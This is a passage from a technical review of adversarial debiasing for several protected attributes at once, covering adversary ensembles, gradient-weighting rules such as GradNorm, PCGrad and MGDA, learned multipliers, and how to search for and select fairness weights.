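One remedy is to retrain the adversaries in turn, freezing the rest each time. When the encoder switches from encoding A to encoding B, one adversary learns to detect the protected attribute in B while another can still detect it in A, so the encoder cannot simply switch back. The encoder's penalty comes from whichever adversary makes the most confident predictions. After 40 rounds, all the adversaries restart from random weights.

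The table gives the results for Arcface. An attacker guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The gaps are percentage-point differences between men and women in how often the system recognises two photographs of the same person. Each gap column is for a different permitted rate of false matches.

| Training | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Gap at 1 false match in 100,000 | Gap at 1 in 10,000 | Gap at 1 in 1,000 |
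|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptors | 82.06% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gender, all adversaries together | 81.84% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gender, one at a time | 73.65% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Gender and race, one at a time for each | 68.43% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Training all the adversaries together barely reduced the attacker's accuracy, while training them one at a time reduced it by 8 points. The pattern was similar on Crystalface, a second recognition network, where the attacker's accuracy was 86.73% originally, 86.42% with all the adversaries trained together and 80.54% with one trained at a time. The outcome gaps on Arcface were only loosely related to leakage. At a rate of 1 false match in 10,000, the model that hid gender better had the larger gap.

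These results are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that the explanation for the instability is correct. Dhar and colleagues did not track where the gender information went during training, so they did not observe it moving back and forth. They also report one result per setting, without a measure of spread.

### MultiPASS

The last row of the table comes from MultiPASS, which gives each attribute its own ensemble. The encoder and the identity classifier minimise

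L_identity + λ_a max_i L_a,i + λ_b max_j L_b,j,

where L_a,i measures how far the output of adversary i for attribute a is from equal probabilities for all groups. The Arcface version has three adversaries for gender and two for race, with both weights set to 10. Dhar and colleagues had used the same weights and ensemble sizes for each attribute alone. Race stands in for skin tone during training because they had no large dataset with skin-tone labels.

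MultiPASS hid gender better than the gender-only model, but the two were trained on different data. The gender-only model used a mixture of face datasets with about twice as many men as women. MultiPASS used a dataset balanced by race, with gender labels that another model had predicted. The extra 5 points of protection could come from the data, the second ensemble or both.

The skin-tone-only model is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same dataset as MultiPASS. On Arcface, the two recognised the same share of matching pairs at each of the three false-match rates. At 1 in 100,000, both recognised 88.1%, compared with 92.9% for the original descriptors. Adding the gender ensemble therefore did not measurably reduce recognition. On Crystalface, adding it also lowered an attacker's accuracy for skin tone from 83.8% to 79.4%. This is some of the better evidence that two attributes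 can share an encoder without destabilising it, although it again rests on single results.

### Adversaries that duplicate one another

An ensemble adds little if all its members learn to detect the same thing. Different random starting weights may not be enough to prevent this. Han and colleagues therefore add a difference loss to an ensemble that predicts one attribute. If H_i is the matrix of adversary i's hidden-layer outputs over a batch, the extra term is

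λ_diff Σ_{i≠j} ‖H_iᵀH_j‖²,

which is zero when the features of different adversaries are orthogonal. An adversary then has to find other evidence of the attribute than its neighbours use.

They tested it on the tweet-sentiment task from their work on missing labels, again with dialect as the protected attribute. They skewed the training data so that 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% in the other were sad. The ensembles had three adversaries. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten random seeds, all as percentages. The gaps are differences between the two dialects.

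| Model | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates | Linear attacker on the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 84.3 ± 1.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 85.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ensemble with difference loss | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |

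Adversarial training made results vary far more between seeds, and an ordinary ensemble did not fix this. The difference loss roughly halved the spread of the true positive gap. The variance of this gap fell by a factor of 3.6 compared with the ordinary ensemble and 4.3 compared with one adversary. With ten runs each, a difference in variance is statistically significant only if one variance is about four times the other, so the gain in stability is likely but not certain. The evidence for a smaller average gap is stronger, because the difference from either baseline is about three times its standard error.

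A linear attacker still recovered the dialect from the hidden layer 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without any adversary. Han and colleagues partly blame the large pretrained encoder, which they kept fixed. That cannot be the whole reason, because the attacked layer comes after two layers that did train, and a linear method for erasing attributes cut the attacker's accuracy to 66.6%. The adversaries' low learning rate is another possible cause.

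Using more than three adversaries brought little further benefit. When λ_diff was too high, the adversaries became orthogonal but predicted the attribute less well. The term that λ_diff weights is a sum over pairs of adversaries, so a larger ensemble needs a smaller λ_diff.

With several attributes, the difference loss should apply only within each attribute's ensemble of adversaries. If it applied between the adversaries for sex and for age, it would stop one of them from using evidence relevant to both attributes, leaving that adversary's attribute less protected.

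### Collapse to one answer

A predictor that gives everyone the same answer defeats every adversary at once. Its penalty stays at the minimum however many attributes there are, whereas each added attribute can increase a useful predictor's penalty. Fairlearn's user guide *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* describes this collapse as a real problem on the Adult census data. It advises training slowly, keeping the losses balanced, and tracking both validation accuracy and the selection rate, which is the share of people who receive a positive prediction. Networks with a single hidden layer worked best in its example.

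The example raises α as 0.3√t and multiplies the learning rate by 0.995 at every step. Training stops once the gap in selection rates between men and women is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80% and the selection rate is between 1% and 99%. The model met these conditions at the third check, with a gap of 0.0035. On the test data, the gap was 0.033, slightly over the limit, and accuracy was 80.6%, not far above the roughly 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. The model predicted a high income for only 7% of women and 10% of men. Because the stopping rule allows selection rates as low as 1%, it rules out complete collapse but can still accept a model that predicts a low income for almost everyone.

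With several protected attributes, developers need the selection rate in every intersectional group. A model that labels every woman attractive and no man attractive has an overall selection rate of 50% on balanced data, so it would pass the Fairlearn limits on that rate.

Collapse, where the model gives the same answer for every input, can have two causes that need different treatment. If the adversaries' weights are so high that a constant answer minimises the objective, a gentler schedule only delays the collapse, and the developer has to lower the weights. If a useful model would achieve a lower value of the objective, training has fallen into a local minimum. To find out which has happened, a developer can train new adversaries on the collapsed model and on an earlier checkpoint, then compare L_Y − Σ_k λ_k L_k for the two. A lower value at the checkpoint points to a local minimum.

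### Targets that push the adversary towards uncertainty

Gradient reversal gives the encoder its weakest signal when the encoding reveals a person's group most clearly. With two groups, if an adversary assigns probability p to the person's true group, the reversed gradient pushes the adversary's score for that group down with a strength of 1 − p. If the encoder instead minimises the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the adversary's output, the strength is p − ½.

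| Probability for the true group | Push from gradient reversal | Push with a uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

Gradient reversal barely changes the encoder when the adversary assigns nearly all probability to the correct group. When the adversary is wrong, the reversed gradient is strong and makes its predictions more wrong, even though a confident wrong prediction reveals a binary attribute as clearly as a correct one. When the adversary predicts a probability of 0.50, the gradients from the two groups cancel on average but not in every batch, so several adversaries that have learned nothing still add noise to the encoder's updates. Training the encoder to move each adversary's output toward a uniform distribution avoids all three problems.

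It can also stop the rotation. Suppose Z equals w for one group and −w for the other, and the adversary's score is vZ. Near zero, the encoder's penalty is roughly v²w²/8 plus a constant. Its gradient is v²w/4, so gradient descent moves w towards zero whatever the sign of v, and small steps do not overshoot.

Uniform targets do not stop information from moving between subspaces. Dhar and colleagues used them throughout, and training all their adversaries together still removed almost nothing. Equal probabilities are also the wrong target when groups differ in size, because an adversary with no information beyond the group sizes should predict each group's share of the data. About 68% of the identities in the gender-only model's training data were male, so unless the batches were balanced, a target of 68% male and 32% female would have been better.

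Klein and Nabi adapt the idea to attributes with many values. A uniform target treats all wrong groups alike, even though mistaking a person for someone similar hides more than mistaking them for someone who looks completely different. Klein and Nabi's focal entropy splits the groups into those most similar to the person's own and the rest, and pushes the adversary towards equal probabilities within each set.

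Focal entropy was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader categories. The task was to predict the category without revealing the class. With ordinary entropy, task accuracy was 70% and an attacker identified the class 16% of the time. Focal entropy raised task accuracy to 82% at the same attacker accuracy. An earlier method that maximises the adversary's loss, as gradient reversal does, had a reported task accuracy of 74% and attacker accuracy of 80%.

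Klein and Nabi give 1% as the ideal attacker accuracy, but no useful model could reach it. Each category contains five classes, so an attacker who knows the right category 82% of the time can guess the class correctly 16% of the time. The focal-entropy model therefore revealed little beyond the category.

The advantage does not extend to attributes such as sex. With only two groups, Klein and Nabi's settings put both in the similar set, so focal entropy becomes ordinary entropy. On the Adult dataset, their attacker predicted sex with 62% accuracy, compared with 68% for the older method, but always guessing "male" would be right about 67% of the time, so neither figure shows much about leakage. The method might suit an attribute with more categories, such as occupation, which has 21, but they protected only one attribute at a time.

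### Why extra discriminators can steady a GAN

Research on GANs seems to suggest the opposite, since adding discriminators often makes training easier. In *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016) trained a generator against several discriminators and got better images in a fraction of the usual number of iterations. They could also use the original GAN objective, which earlier work had to modify. The generator minimises F(V_1, …, V_N), where V_i is the score of discriminator i. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), F can be the mean or the maximum, and with the maximum the generator trains against the best discriminator at each step. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes the method as an ensemble of discriminators with limited capacity.

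All these discriminators are trained to tell real data from artificial data. The generator's only task is to match the real data, and doing so defeats every discriminator. Their gradients may differ at a given step, but they all lead toward the same solution, so averaging them mostly reduces noise. Averaging also limits rotation, because each of N discriminators gets a weight of 1/N in the generator's loss and the weights sum to 1 however large N is.

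Adversaries for sex, age and ethnicity have different targets, and the encoder's task conflicts with each of them to a different degree. The equilibrium is a compromise in which some adversaries may still do better than chance. Averaging K adversaries would keep the total weight constant, but it would also cut the weight protecting each attribute to 1/K of its former value. If the developer keeps the original weights, the total grows with every added attribute, and when the attributes overlap, so does the rotation in the training dynamics.

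The same difference affects other ways of combining discriminators. *Dropout-GAN* (2018) randomly leaves some discriminators out of the generator's update in each batch, which encourages more varied output. The remaining discriminators still train the generator toward the same goal. If a debiasing method left out the adversary for age, nothing in that batch would discourage the encoder from revealing age. Bose and Hamilton also use a random set of adversaries at each step, but they switch off the filters for the omitted attributes too, so the system is not meant to hide those attributes then.

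Taking the maximum of the losses has a similar problem. PASS does this within an ensemble of adversaries that all predict the same attribute. Across attributes, it would penalise only the largest loss, so the encoder could alternate between hiding sex and hiding age. The losses would also need a common scale, or the attribute with the most categories might always be the one penalised.

A softer version gives more weight to the worst loss without ignoring the others. *HMAMP* (2024), which generates antimicrobial peptides, minimises −Σ_k log(b − ℓ_k), where ℓ_k is the generator's loss against discriminator k and b is an upper bound on all the losses. This weights the gradient of each loss by 1/(b − ℓ_k), so with b = 1, a loss of 0.9 gets five times the weight of a loss of 0.5. Su and Yin (2020) adapt the same approach to sharpening images in *HypervolGAN*, because they found that balancing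 more than one adversarial loss by hand was difficult and slow. In debiasing, such a formula can steady training, but it also determines which attribute gets the most protection.

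## Setting the weights by rule during training

Searching for weights by hand means trying many more settings with each added attribute. Escobedo and colleagues' grid for two adversaries had 36 settings, and four attributes at the same resolution would need 1,296. Several rules avoid this search by setting the weights during a single training run. Most come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks through a shared encoder. Applying them to debiasing means treating each adversary as another task. This causes trouble because training should make the ordinary tasks succeed but the adversaries fail.

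### Balancing the size of the gradients

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the weights until each task's gradient has a suitable size. Each training step has four parts:

1. The method measures the length G_k of each task's weighted gradient at the last shared layer, and the average length Ḡ.
2. It divides each loss by its value at the start of training, then divides this ratio by the average ratio over all tasks. The result, r_k, is above 1 for a task that is learning slowly.
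3. It moves each weight so that G_k gets closer to Ḡ·r_k^q. The developer chooses the exponent q, which the paper calls α.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

With q = 0, every gradient should have the same length. A larger q gives more weight to slow tasks. Measuring gradients at only one layer limits the extra computation, and the method added about 5% to the training time on a dataset of indoor scenes.

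GradNorm corrects for arbitrary units. Dividing ages by 120 instead of 60 makes the squared error four times smaller, and GradNorm compensates by making the weight four times as large. But it doesn't determine which attribute should matter more. With q = 0, each adversary's gradient on the encoder is as large as the task's, so adding adversaries shrinks the task's share of the total gradient size. A developer who wants to protect race more strongly than age still has to multiply the target gradient norm for race by a factor chosen by hand.

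The method also needs a measure of progress for each adversary. The estimated leakage, H(A_k) − L_k, is a suitable measure because it raises an adversary's weight when its attribute leaks more. Using the adversary's own loss has the opposite effect: an adversary that predicts sex well has a low loss, so the method treats it as having learned quickly and lowers its weight just when sex leaks most.

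Even then, equal gradient lengths may not determine the weights. With one adversary, the task gradient and the weighted reversed gradient cancel at any equilibrium, so their lengths are equal whatever λ is. A positive q does select a λ, because the r_k must then be equal too, which means leakage has to shrink by the same proportion as the task loss. That goal is arbitrary because it depends on how much the untrained encoder leaked.

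With two adversaries, it may be impossible to make the gradients equal in length. Three gradients of equal length cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart, but the two adversaries' directions in the worked game are 127 degrees apart. With q = 0, the only settings that satisfy the rule in that game give zero weight to both adversaries or zero weight to the task.

GradNorm can also give too much weight to an adversary that has been beaten. In a test on face photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers for glasses and head pose always ended up predicting the most common class. They warn that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such "stuck" tasks. Debiasing aims to leave adversaries in this state, able only to guess the most common group. A beaten adversary's gradient is close to zero, so with a small q GradNorm raises its weight to restore the gradient's length. This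 mostly amplifies noise and takes weight away from the main task.

### Projection with several adversaries

Other rules change the direction of the gradients. With one adversary, Zhang and colleagues remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Repeating this for several adversaries in turn can bring back what an earlier projection removed.

Suppose the task gradient is (1, 1) and the adversaries' gradients are (1, 0) for attribute A and (−0.6, 0.8) for attribute B, as in the worked game. Removing the task gradient's component along A's gradient leaves (0, 1). Removing the component along B's gradient from that leaves (0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along A's gradient. A step against this vector still lowers the loss of A's adversary, by about half as much as a step against the original task gradient would.

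Projecting in the opposite order gives (0, 0.84). Its dot product with B's gradient is 0.67, compared with 0.2 before any projection, so the two projections more than triple how much the task step helps B's adversary.

The alternative is to remove the whole span of the adversaries' gradients at once. If these gradients are the columns of a matrix H and are linearly independent, the remaining task gradient is

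g − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀg.

A small step along what is left of the task gradient leaves every adversary's loss unchanged. In the example, however, nothing is left, because the two adversaries' gradients are independent and span the whole two-dimensional space. The predictor's updates then only counter the adversaries, and it learns nothing about its task. A milder rule that only forbids helping an adversary would not solve this. The task gradient (1, 1) equals 1.75 times A's gradient plus 1.25 times B's, so every step that lowers the task loss also helps at least one adversary.

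Real networks have far more parameters than adversaries, so the adversaries' gradients span only a few directions. How much the projection hinders task learning depends on how much of the task gradient lies in those directions, which may be a lot if the attributes are closely related to the task. The projection also needs a separate gradient for each adversary. When attributes are strongly correlated, their adversaries' gradients may differ mainly by batch noise, in which case the projection removes a direction determined largely by noise.

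### PCGrad

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a pairwise version called PCGrad. It compares each task's gradient with the others in random order. If the dot product with another gradient is negative, the two conflict, and PCGrad removes the first gradient's component along the other. It then sums the adjusted gradients. Unlike the projection of Zhang and colleagues, PCGrad leaves alone gradients that don't conflict, and it adjusts the adversaries' gradients as well as the task's.

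PCGrad has the same problem with several adversaries. The encoder minimises −L_k, so in the example the adversaries contribute the gradients (−1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8), and all three gradients conflict. With every weight equal to 1, PCGrad's combined gradient averages (0.36, 0.06) over the random orders, compared with (0.6, 0.2) for the plain sum. A step against either vector still helps A's adversary, so removing conflicts between pairs doesn't guarantee a final step without conflict.

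The weights still matter in PCGrad because each adversary's adjusted gradient contributes to the sum in proportion to its λ_k. The weights are all 1 unless the developer changes them.

With two objectives, PCGrad can stop wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For a task and one adversary, the gradients are exactly opposite at the equilibrium for every positive λ, so PCGrad can stop at any of these equilibria. Yu and colleagues argue that noise makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely in practice. Noise may prevent training from stopping, but it doesn't steer the encoder towards a fairer model.

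PCGrad can be slow because it needs every task's full gradient. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that PCGrad took about 35 times as long as a plain sum of losses on CelebA with 40 tasks. On a street-scene dataset with two tasks, it took only about 30% longer.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI*, applied the same projection to race and sex together. Their predictor was a logistic regression, and each attribute had a penalty instead of an adversary. The penalty was on the squared differences between groups in true positive and false positive rates. One dataset covered 10,673 patients in addiction treatment, and the other 9,349 patients with sepsis. The gaps below are averages of the differences in the two rates, in percentage points.

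| Data and method | AUROC | Gap for race | Gap for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction, no debiasing | 0.8640 | 5.13 | 5.74 |
| Addiction, adversarial debiasing | 0.8615 | 3.95 | 4.55 |
| Addiction, constrained training | 0.8265 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| Addiction, projection | 0.8605 | 3.65 | 4.27 |
| Sepsis, no debiasing | 0.7425 | 7.53 | 3.51 |
| Sepsis, adversarial debiasing | 0.7385 | 4.92 | 3.95 |
| Sepsis, constrained training | 0.7154 | 2.45 | 2.82 |
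| Sepsis, projection | 0.7323 | 3.93 | 3.26 |

Projection left slightly smaller gaps than adversarial debiasing in all four comparisons, but its AUROC was also slightly lower in both AUROC comparisons. The smaller gaps may therefore reflect a different trade-off with AUROC rather than a better one. Wang and Yang ran the two rival methods at their default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved them. The differences are also small given the amount of data. Only 292 of the sepsis patients who died were non-white, so the true positive rate for that group has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

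### Minimum-norm descent

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, use a rule called the multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA. At every step it chooses the weights c_k that solve

minimise ‖Σ_k c_k g_k‖², with every c_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k c_k = 1,

where g_k is the gradient of objective k. If the shortest combination is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no direction lowers all the losses at once to first order, and the algorithm stops at what is called a Pareto-stationary point.

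For two gradients, the weight on the first is (g_2 − g_1)·g_2 / ‖g_1 − g_2‖², clipped to lie between 0 and 1. With g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (0, 4), the first weight is 16/17, so nearly all the weight goes to the smaller gradient. The combined gradient is (16/17, 4/17), and a small step against it lowers both losses by the same amount. With equal weights, the second loss would fall 16 times as fast as the first.

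MGDA therefore also depends on how the losses are scaled, but unlike in a plain sum, scaling an adversary's loss down gives it more influence on the step. If an adversary's gradient is zero, that adversary gets all the weight and training stops, even if the task could still improve without reducing fairness.

In the worked game with an adversary for A alone, MGDA can stop in the wrong place in two ways. At w = (1, 1), the task gradient is zero, so MGDA stops immediately with a leakage of 1. This model is on the Pareto front because any protection would raise the task loss, but it offers no protection. MGDA may therefore do very little if a developer starts it from a fully trained predictor. At w = (0, 0), the leakage gradient is zero, so MGDA stops again, with a task loss of 2. This model isn't on the front, since w = (0, 1) has the same leakage and a task loss of 1. Sener and Koltun point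 out that every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse may not be true.

The Pareto front contains compromises ranging from no protection to full protection, and the rule does not favour the fairer ones. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) describes a variant that combines MGDA with the weighted Chebyshev method so that developers can express a preference, but they then have to choose weights again.

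The basic algorithm needs one backward pass through the encoder for each objective. Sener and Koltun need only one pass because they calculate the weights from the gradients with respect to the representation Z. This suits adversaries that take Z as input, because gradient reversal already computes those gradients. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) notes that the basic algorithm gives biased estimates of the weights when training on small batches. The guarantee of improving every objective also holds only until the adversaries retrain.

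### Race and gender on Adult and COMPAS

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, used the minimum-norm rule to train a small neural network for demographic parity on race and gender together, again without adversaries. For each attribute, they used a smooth approximation of the difference in positive predictions between the two groups, so that gradient descent could reduce it. They divided each gradient by the initial value of its loss to put the objectives on a common scale.

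The method adds 0.1 times the task loss to each fairness objective to keep the model from collapsing to one answer. This factor affects the balance between accuracy and fairness, so the method still has a weight set by hand.

They compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a set of models matches or beats. A larger value is better.

| Dataset | Minimum-norm rule | Sum of losses | No fairness objective |
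|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
| Adult (income) | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.05 |

The advantage over the sum of losses is small on COMPAS and very large on Adult. But the sum did no better on Adult than a model with no fairness objective, which suggests that its fairness terms had little effect. Padh and colleagues do not describe tuning the weights in the sum. Its losses may also have been on different scales, in which case the normalisation could explain much of the difference.

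Building each front from the best models across the epochs of a single training run also favours the minimum-norm rule. A run with fixed weights moves towards a single compromise, so it may never reach the rest of the front. Developers who use fixed weights would normally train several models with different weights, but the comparison doesn't include this. Hypervolume also combines the goals into one number, so it doesn't show how much disparity remained for race or for gender.

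The Adult dataset may be an easy test of how to balance these two attributes. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) treated them as separate objectives in another gradient-based method and found no conflict between them on it.

### Learned multipliers

Instead of choosing λ_k, a developer can set a limit ε_k on the leakage of each attribute and let training find the weight. The encoder still minimises L_Y − Σ_k λ_k L_k. After each step, the weights change by

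λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η_λ(Î_k − ε_k)), where Î_k = H(A_k) − L_k

is the leakage that the adversary detects and η_λ is a separate learning rate. A weight rises while leakage is above its limit and falls while leakage is below it. If training settles, each attribute is either at its limit or below it with a weight of zero. The rule needs no extra backward passes.

In the worked game, suppose the limit is 0.04 for both A and B. Without adversaries, B leaks exactly 0.04, so its weight stays at zero at first. As the weight on A rises, B leaks more, so its weight rises too. Training settles at weights of 6.25 for A and 3.75 for B, with a task loss of 1.00. The rule corrects for this spillover without a search, which is its main attraction when there are several attributes.

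If an adversary falls behind the encoder, Î_k is too low, and the rule reduces the weight too soon.

A model can always meet limits on leakage alone by making a constant prediction, which leaks nothing, but very strict limits may push training to that useless solution. Padh and colleagues include a baseline that learns multipliers for fairness constraints. For demographic parity on Adult, it had no measurable gap and an error rate of 24%, the same as a constant classifier.

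If the task loss also has a limit, the model may be unable to meet all the limits at once. In the worked game with A alone, no model has both a leakage below 0.04 and a task loss below 0.5. If both limits have learned weights, both weights grow forever. With slow updates, their ratio settles at about 2.5, which gives a leakage of 0.08 and a task loss of 0.52, so the model misses both limits. The gradients also keep growing, which eventually makes plain gradient descent diverge. Capping the weights prevents this, but the developer then has to choose the cap.

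If the encoder cannot bring leakage below the limit, perhaps because the adversary's estimate is noisy, λ_k rises at every step until the adversary's term outweighs the task loss. A weight that keeps rising while leakage stays flat is a sign that the limit is too strict.

Learned multipliers also add another source of oscillation. The weight keeps rising as long as leakage is above the limit, even if the encoder is already correcting it, so leakage can overshoot. For one encoder parameter and an adversary that responds immediately, small steps produce oscillation around the solution when

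η_λ/η > c²/(4a²),

where η is the encoder's learning rate, c is the curvature of its objective and a is the rate at which leakage changes with the parameter. For A alone in the worked game, with a limit of 0.04, c is 10 and a is 0.4. The weight would have to learn more than 156 times as fast as the encoder to cause oscillation. With a curvature of 0.1 and the same a, it could do so while learning at only 1/64 of the encoder's rate. These oscillations die out in this simple model, but slow adversaries and large steps can make them worse. A low η_λ helps, at the cost of a longer wait for the weights to settle.

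*FairGrad* (2022), which is unrelated to Wang and Yang's method of the same name, also aims for a given level of fairness instead of a weighted compromise. It changes the weights of training examples, not of adversaries.

### The case for fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 give reason to doubt that the multi-task rules are worth the extra computation. In one, Kurin and colleagues compared several rules, including PCGrad and MGDA, with a plain, equally weighted sum of losses in image recognition and simulated robot control, using standard safeguards against overfitting for every method. No rule consistently beat equal weights. On a set of 50 robot tasks, training with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

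Kurin and colleagues suggest that the rules looked better in earlier work partly because they act as regularisers. MGDA, for example, can stop before fully minimising the losses, which may reduce overfitting. This benefit may not carry over to debiasing, where stopping early can leave the protected attribute in the representation.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) argue for tuned weights over equal ones in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into two languages and tried nine fixed pairs of weights. GradNorm, PCGrad and MGDA only reached compromises between the two languages that fixed weights could also reach, and in most runs their weights hardly changed during training. For French and Romanian, the rules stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse on test data than a fixed split of about 30 to 70.

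Tuning accounted for many of the apparent differences between methods. Changing which three learning rates were tried caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. But a proper search requires many training runs. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each pair of languages to trace the front, and they acknowledge that such a grid takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

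In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) replied that the earlier tests were too easy. They found that rules clearly beat equal weights when the tasks interfered more strongly. The table shows the average percentage change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task. They obtained the fixed weights by running one of the rules and averaging its weights.

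| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Good fixed weights came close to the best rule on all three problems, which supports Xin and colleagues. The rules' weights also settled as training went on. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding good weights, not from changing them at every step. However, the rules had found those weights. Fixed weights could also be less reliable. On the molecules, one set gave results from about −50% to −95% in different runs.

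The original *GradNorm* experiments partly support this. Retraining with each weight fixed at its average from a GradNorm run matched the full method on one network but did somewhat worse on another. *AutoScale* (2025) uses the rules as a guide for choosing fixed weights. It found that the best ones tend to produce gradients of similar size, and it selects weights using measurements of this kind.

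*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that fixed weights can still miss parts of the Pareto front, even with linear models. Gama and Grassi suggest that this matters less for very large networks, but they don't test it.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with fixed targets, but adversaries keep learning as the encoder changes. The closest work on debiasing doesn't compare GradNorm, PCGrad and MGDA in adversarial training. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, treat adversarial debiasing as a multi-objective problem and use a modified gradient step. They report better fairness at similar or higher accuracy on Adult. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses MGDA, but with a single fairness objective and no adversary.

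Apparently no published test has trained several fairness adversaries under these rules and compared the results with those from well-tuned fixed weights, so it is unknown whether the critics' conclusion holds for debiasing. A rule can still help find starting weights, but it is untested whether it can replace tuning when several adversaries share an encoder.

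## Searching for weights and checking the result

With six values per weight, a grid for four attributes has 1,296 settings. Running each on five folds, as Escobedo and colleagues did for two attributes, takes 6,480 training runs with just one learning rate and one random seed. Each trained model also needs a new attacker for every attribute, which adds 25,920 smaller runs. Few developers have enough compute for this, so they need a search that uses less and a rule for choosing among the models it produces.

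### Cheaper searches

Cerrato and colleagues chose all the other settings before varying the fairness weight. For each of 15 random splits of a dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of these settings with debiasing switched off. They then retrained the combination with the best AUROC on the task at 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. With threefold cross-validation, this takes 311 training runs per split, compared with 3,300 for trying every combination at every weight. This approach assumes that settings that suit the task also suit debiasing, which is doubtful for the adversary's own settings, such as its depth. They cannot affect the task score while debiasing is off, so the search picks them at random.

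A developer could also tune each adversary alone and then multiply all the weights by a common factor. With six values to try for each weight, four attributes need 24 settings, plus six for the factor. This method assumes that the ratios between the separately tuned weights are still right when the adversaries train together. That assumption fails in the worked game with a leakage limit of 0.04, because B needs no weight when tuned alone but needs 3.75 once A is also protected, and multiplying zero by a common factor still gives zero.

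Searching for one shared weight requires testing only six settings. The developer first divides each adversary's loss by its value when the adversary ignores Z, so that arbitrary units, such as the scale used for age, don't affect the weighting. Sharing one weight assumes that equal relative weights protect every attribute acceptably, although some attributes are much more closely tied to the task than others.

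Random search draws all the weights at once, usually on a logarithmic scale. Sixty draws have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of settings, however many attributes there are. But the settings that work may make up much less than 5% of the range searched. If each of four weights must fall within the right sixth of its range, only one setting in 1,296 works, and 60 draws have less than a 5% chance of finding one.

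Model-based search, such as Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It works best when similar weights give similar results, which they don't always do. Nicollier and colleagues varied two interacting weights in their synthetic image-retrieval test, which uses no adversary. One weight set the overall strength of the regularisation, and the other set the share of it that applied to the whole batch instead of to each group. With that share at 0.25, the retrieval score was 90.7% at a strength of 1/3, but only 5.2% at 1/4 and 6.3% at 1/2.

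A search that changes one weight at a time can also get stuck. In the same grid, a search that began at a strength of 1/2 would have stopped at 81.6%, because no change to either weight alone improved that score. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the very low scores may be due to failed training rather than bad weights.

### How the selection rule changes the winner

The invented results below show four settings for a model that is 85% accurate without debiasing. The gaps are differences in true positive rates, in percentage points.

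| Setting | Weights for sex, age | Accuracy | Gap for sex | Gap for age | Largest gap between intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 84% | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Q | 4, 1 | 82% | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| R | 2, 3 | 81% | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| S | 20, 20 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the options other than S, Q has the lowest average gap over the two attributes, at 6.5 points. R has the smallest gap for its worse attribute, at 7 points, but the largest gap between intersectional groups. A developer who cares most about those groups would choose P.

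Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe such rules as cases of the generalised mean. For n gaps v_1, …, v_n it is

M_p = ((v_1^p + … + v_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the largest gap. The choice between Q and R switches before p reaches 2, where Q scores 7.9 and R scores 7.0. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much a large disparity for one group matters, and developers should do this before they see the results.

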